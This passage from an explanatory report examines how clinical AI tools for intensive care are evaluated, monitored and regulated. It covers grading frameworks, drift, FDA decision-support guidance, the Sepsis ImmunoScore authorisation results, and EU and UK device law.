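Thirty votes give a ratio of 0.43, and a unanimous vote gives 1. All six proposed domains passed, as did 21 of the 24 more specific criteria:

| Domain | What evaluators look for |
|---|---|
| Integration | Clear goals, evidence and relevance to this patient |
| Mastery | Sound reasoning, honesty about uncertainty and ethical conduct |
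| Precision | Accurate, current, specific and unbiased content |
| Applicability | Steps that staff can carry out in this unit |
| Comprehensiveness | The whole clinical picture, including harms and the patient's wishes |
| Timeliness | Recognition of urgency and the right order and timing of actions |

Several of these criteria would help identify an error on a clear case. A reply that overlooked obvious shock should score badly for accuracy and for recognising urgency. But the framework has no criterion for how much clinicians agree about the case, so evaluators would have to add one themselves. The panel rejected a criterion on whether the reply offers alternatives, which got 27 votes. The steering committee thought other criteria covered it, but it would have been particularly useful on disputed cases, where a good reply should mention the other reasonable choice.

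Averaging the scores can hide a dangerous error. If a reply recommended a lethal dose and scored 1 out of 5 on two criteria because of it, but 5 on the other 19, its average would still be 4.6. A hospital could avoid this by failing any reply with a dangerous error, whatever its other scores.

The vote shows only that the panel considered the criteria necessary and relevant. Yeh and colleagues have not tested whether higher scores are associated with better outcomes for patients. They report good agreement among eight clinicians who used the framework to score reports on intensive care patients (0.836 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and closer agreement between the clinicians and an automated grader (0.975). They had submitted that study but not yet published it. Agreement on typical reports doesn't show that the grader would catch a rare dangerous one.

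Many other proposals for assessing clinical AI have had even less testing. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, a review that proposes a separate framework with a similar name, found that many papers on the subject lacked rigorous validation and some had no methods section.

### Local approval and monitoring

A tool that works well at one hospital may not work at another, as the differences in the Epic model's accuracy show. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals formally govern their AI tools, validate them locally, and keep monitoring them. Many hospitals assign governance to a committee.

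A committee that approves tools could ask vendors about failures on clear cases. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Jonathan Kron, who runs BloodGPT, a company that uses AI to interpret blood tests, similarly proposes that each tool have a "nutrition label" that includes its known failure modes and the date the model last changed. He says hospitals should reject any tool without one. But a label can list only the failures that someone has looked for.

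A tool's accuracy can change after approval as the patients or the software change, which is known as drift. Holly Wiberg, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told TechTarget that developers often revise language models, so hospitals need to keep checking them and should automate the checks. A revision could make a tool fail on clear cases that it handled correctly when the hospital approved it.

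Many hospitals may be unable to monitor AI models continuously. Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer of UC Davis Health, said that most organisations have no way to do so. This is his impression rather than a survey result, and he now runs a company that sells a health AI platform.

Even continuous monitoring can miss drift on clear cases if it tracks only overall accuracy. Suppose a tool assesses 2,000 patients a month, of whom 40 plainly need urgent treatment. After an update, its error rate on those 40 rises from 1% to 5%, while its performance on everyone else stays the same. That adds fewer than two errors a month and lowers overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for a dashboard to flag. But if clinicians reviewed the urgent cases separately, they would find about 12 errors in six months instead of the expected two or three.

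Acting on a tool's advice makes its accuracy harder to measure. When a tool correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate, staff may treat the patient in time to prevent the deterioration. A monitoring system that compares warnings with outcomes will then count the warning as a false alarm. This problem should be greatest in clear cases, because staff treat nearly all of those patients promptly.

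Hospitals depend on clinicians to notice and report AI errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output, but warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. A clinician who catches an obvious error may ignore the advice without reporting it, so hospitals need a quick way for staff to report errors even when no patient was harmed.

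## What regulators require

Medical device law is binding, whereas reporting guidelines and many hospital checks are voluntary. Regulators can keep a product off the market until its developer supplies evidence. But the law applies only to software that counts as a medical device, and in the United States some decision support software does not.

### When American law treats decision support as a device

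The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result or a guideline.
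3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on how it interprets these conditions. Although final, the guidance is not binding, because FDA describes it as its current thinking and only the statute has legal force.

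FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It also treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from a patient's record as a pattern, so software that uses them to warn of deterioration is a device. FDA lists sepsis alerts as devices too. It does not discuss the tools in the dosing and language model columns below by name, so the entries in those columns are inferences from its reasoning.

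| Condition | Sepsis alert | Vasopressor dosing tool | Language model that suggests diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Fails if it tracks frequent readings | Fails if it tracks frequent readings | Met if it reads only notes and single results |
| Uses medical information | Met if the inputs are single results | Met if the inputs are single results | Met |
| Recommends without directing | Fails, because an alarm is a specific output | Fails if it names one dose | Met if it offers doctors several options |
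| Professional can review the basis | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Depends on urgency and on what it discloses |

A dosing tool could avoid regulation if its advice were less specific and less urgent. One of FDA's examples of unregulated software uses a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry to suggest several intravenous fluids. The AI Clinician instead recommends one dose of vasopressor for the next few hours, which would almost certainly make it a regulated device.

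The language model is the hardest of the three to classify. FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing in plain language how they built and validated the software, and by having its output identify missing or unexpected data. A developer that can't explain what its model learned from would struggle to provide that description. Advice to patients never qualifies for the exclusion, which covers only recommendations to professionals, though FDA may choose not to enforce device rules for some low-risk products. A general chatbot that a doctor happens to consult may fall outside device law, because a product's legal status depends on what its maker intends it to do.

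### Urgent decisions and the 2026 revision

Parts of the industry disliked FDA's 2022 version of the guidance. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment first, although it usually does when changes are more than minor.

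The main change is that FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation, though these products are still legally devices, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This policy applies if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that names a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable.

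FDA has relaxed enforcement for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is appropriate. This is close to the definition of a clear case, where an error would be most obvious. The guidance gives no method for establishing that only one option is appropriate, such as asking several clinicians independently. Software that confidently names the wrong treatment also gives a single recommendation, and without testing, nobody can tell it from software that is right.

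However, the exemption should rarely apply in intensive care because it does not cover urgent decisions. FDA would not enforce the rules for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements, but it would if the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, it would not enforce them for a tool that predicts deaths in the year after a lung transplant, but it would for one that predicts deaths in hospital from near real-time measurements, which staff might have to act on at once.

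The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It adds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, increases when people must act urgently. The simulated intensive care study could not test this because its physicians were under no time pressure.

The revision also changed which condition urgency falls under, though the result for a sepsis alert is the same. National Law Review's summary of the 2022 version lists time-critical decisions among the factors that showed whether software was recommending or directing. In the 2026 version, they fall mainly under the professional's ability to review the advice, and the January correction removed a leftover reference.

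The FDA withdrew a guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The version of the decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still refers developers to the withdrawn document.

### How FDA assessed a sepsis product

In April 2024, FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis. It was the first AI tool for sepsis that the agency had authorised, but MedTech Dive reported at the time that hospitals were already using sepsis tools FDA had not reviewed. Prenosis used the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market.

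The software uses up to 22 measurements, including blood pressure, white cell count and two blood markers of inflammation. It gives a score from 0 to 100 and places the patient in one of four risk categories. A clinician orders it once, like a laboratory test, for a patient who already has suspected sepsis and a blood culture order, whereas the Epic sepsis model monitors patients continuously. FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, includes a warning that nobody has validated the software for use in intensive care units.

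Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients from three hospitals and tested it on patients from three others. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024) that they had planned a single test group that included patients from the training hospitals, but kept those patients separate at FDA's direction. The separation may have been incomplete. FDA's summary describes the three test hospitals as independent of those used for training and tuning, but also lists 180 tuning patients from two of them.

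For the reference standard, three physicians who had not seen the software's score read each patient's whole record and judged whether the patient had sepsis within 24 hours of the test. A physician who was unsure could answer "indeterminate" but then had to choose yes or no. The physicians worked at the hospital that had treated the patient, which FDA advises against, so Prenosis had physicians from other hospitals judge 70 of the cases again. Their verdicts matched the original ones in 68.

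Prenosis had set a target AUROC of at least 0.75, and the software reached 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86) against the majority verdict. The share of patients with sepsis also rose from one category to the next, as the developers had required:

| Risk category | Patients | Had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (13%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (70%) |

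Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it when the score appeared, so for most of them the software helped diagnose sepsis rather than predict it. The study tested the software alone and did not compare clinicians' decisions with and without it.

### Results where the physicians agreed

FDA's summary does break the results down by agreement, at least in part. It gives a second set of figures for patients on whom all three physicians agreed, where the AUROC was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90). It gives no separate figures for the patients on whom they disagreed, but subtracting one set from the other produces them:

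| | All three agreed (530 patients) | They disagreed (168 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 84 | 67 |
| Of these, rated low risk | 5 (6%) | 2 (3%) |
| Of these, rated low or medium risk | 15 (18%) | 12 (18%) |
| Patients without sepsis | 446 | 101 |
| Of these, rated high or very high risk | 137 (31%) | 48 (48%) |

The subtraction assumes that the agreed cases are a subset of the full set. The totals are sums of the rows in FDA's table, because the table's headings give slightly different numbers.

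The software raised fewer false alarms on cases where the physicians agreed than on the others, and it missed about the same share of sepsis cases in both groups. The AUROC calculated from the four categories alone is about 0.80 for the agreed cases and 0.69 for the others. These results are evidence against the strong form of the worry about clear cases. The weaker form has some support, because the software rated five patients "sepsis unlikely" although all three physicians concluded that they had sepsis.

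Those five may not have been clear cases at the bedside. The physicians judged them with hindsight, and three people will sometimes agree by chance. Across agreed and disputed cases, the software rated seven patients with sepsis as low risk, which concerned FDA. The summary compares their outcomes with those of all the patients with sepsis. None of the seven died in hospital or needed a ventilator or vasopressor in the first 24 hours, and one went to intensive care. According to the summary, patients whose risk the software underestimated tended to be less ill. That makes the errors less dangerous, but it doesn't show whether a doctor would have found the errors obvious.

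### What later sepsis software must show

FDA's decision also set rules for later products of the same kind. In its order to Prenosis, FDA (2024) lists "special controls", binding requirements that any similar sepsis software must meet. Developers have to:

- test on representative patients, and justify and describe the reference standard;
- report results by hospital, demographic group, specific use and type of equipment that supplied the data;
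- show that outputs presented as risk scores are monotonic, meaning that they move consistently in one direction;
- show that users can operate the software safely and interpret its results;
- describe in the labelling any situations in which the software may not perform as expected;
- monitor performance after release and tell users how the software is currently performing.

The order does not require results broken down by level of agreement among clinicians. Prenosis supplied some, but a later developer could meet the listed requirements without supplying any.

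Some of the tests might not catch a model that ignores a vital sign, even though they sound as if they would. The monotonicity check in the ImmunoScore review tested whether sepsis became more common from one risk category to the next. Researchers have tested mortality models differently, by checking whether a patient's score rises when their blood pressure becomes dangerous. Prenosis also added small random errors to the measurements to confirm that the score stayed stable, but a model that ignored blood pressure would do very well on that test because errors in blood pressure wouldn't change its score.

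The user study had a similar limit. Thirty clinicians, half of them nurses, looked at an image of the results screen over a video call and answered questions about it. All of them passed, so they could read the screen, but the study did not show whether they would reject a wrong score, even though FDA lists overreliance as one of the product's risks.

Monitoring after release is unlikely to fill the gap. Prenosis plans to review a random sample of patients at some hospitals once a year or after 750 orders. It will use an automatic rule to determine who had sepsis, because physicians cannot judge so many records. The company accepts that the rule will label too many patients as septic. Without physicians' judgments, the data will also no longer show which cases physicians agree on.

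Not all sepsis products that FDA has cleared since then work like this one. For example, the version of Cytovale's IntelliSep that FDA cleared in November 2025 is a laboratory test on blood cells, not software that reads a patient's record.

### Changing and monitoring software after authorisation

Sepsis ImmunoScore is "locked", so the model does not change as it sees new patients. Developers who want to update a model usually need a new FDA review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which FDA agrees to in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The IntelliSep clearance did not include a plan. Such a plan could help catch new failures on clear cases, but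 only if the agreed tests included separate results for those cases.

The FDA has moved more slowly on monitoring. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including after release. In September 2025, it asked the public how developers and hospitals should measure AI devices' performance in everyday use. Neither document creates duties, so the monitoring required for sepsis software comes from the special controls.

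### The European Union

Medical software in the European Union comes under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, and AI software will also come under the AI Act of 2024. Under the device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could with a sepsis alert or a vasopressor recommendation. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in these classes before they go on sale.

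The AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment of it. Most AI decision support for intensive care would therefore be high-risk. Developers can combine the paperwork for the two laws, so they do not need separate assessments.

| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | High-risk duties in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Clinical evidence that the device performs as intended | Appropriate accuracy, with the level stated in the instructions |
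| Human oversight | Design and instructions that reduce errors in use | Users must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and override it |
| Monitoring | Surveillance after sale and reports of serious incidents | A plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life |

The device regulation already applies, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the products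 to which the high-risk duties apply directly, so developers of decision support may never have to meet them in this form.

The duty of human oversight gives clinicians a way to reject obvious errors, but it does not ensure that they will. A developer could provide an override button and a warning about automation bias without measuring how often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation.

### The United Kingdom

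The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These rules derive from older European directives and put much software in the lowest risk class, where developers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said it plans to move many of these products into higher classes. It also accepts many devices approved under European rules, so a European assessment often determines what British hospitals can buy. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation.

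In June 2025, Great Britain brought in stricter rules on how medical devices are monitored after sale. Developers must collect data on how their products perform and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The agency has been testing ways to regulate AI devices through its AI Airlock programme, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. Neither the programme nor the commission's advice is binding on developers.

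### Would a developer have to find failures on clear cases?

None of these laws expressly requires a developer to test whether software fails on cases where clinicians agree. The American special controls for sepsis software come closest, because they require a justified reference standard and results for several subgroups. But those subgroups are defined by patient, hospital, use and equipment, not by how certain the diagnosis was. The European and British rules require evidence of performance but let developers propose how to break it down.

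A regulator could still ask for such a test. FDA's published summary of Sepsis ImmunoScore includes separate results for unanimous cases, so the test is practical, at least when several physicians have already judged every patient. European rules require developers to identify foreseeable risks. A notified body could argue that failure on obvious emergencies is now a foreseeable risk of clinical AI and expect the developer to look for it. That would be an interpretation, because the law doesn't mention agreement among clinicians.

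Disclosure rules are stronger once a developer knows about a failure. American labelling must cover situations where the software may perform poorly, so a company that found its sepsis software missed patients in obvious shock would have to address this in the labelling. The AI Act will similarly require instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health. These duties could discourage developers from testing clear cases separately, since a company that never does so may have nothing to disclose.

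Incident reports can reveal a failure that testing missed, but usually after it has endangered someone. The EU's medical device regulation also covers malfunctions that might have caused serious harm, so it could cover a dangerous recommendation that a doctor caught in time. But the developer would have to learn about the error first, and clinicians may not report the errors they catch.
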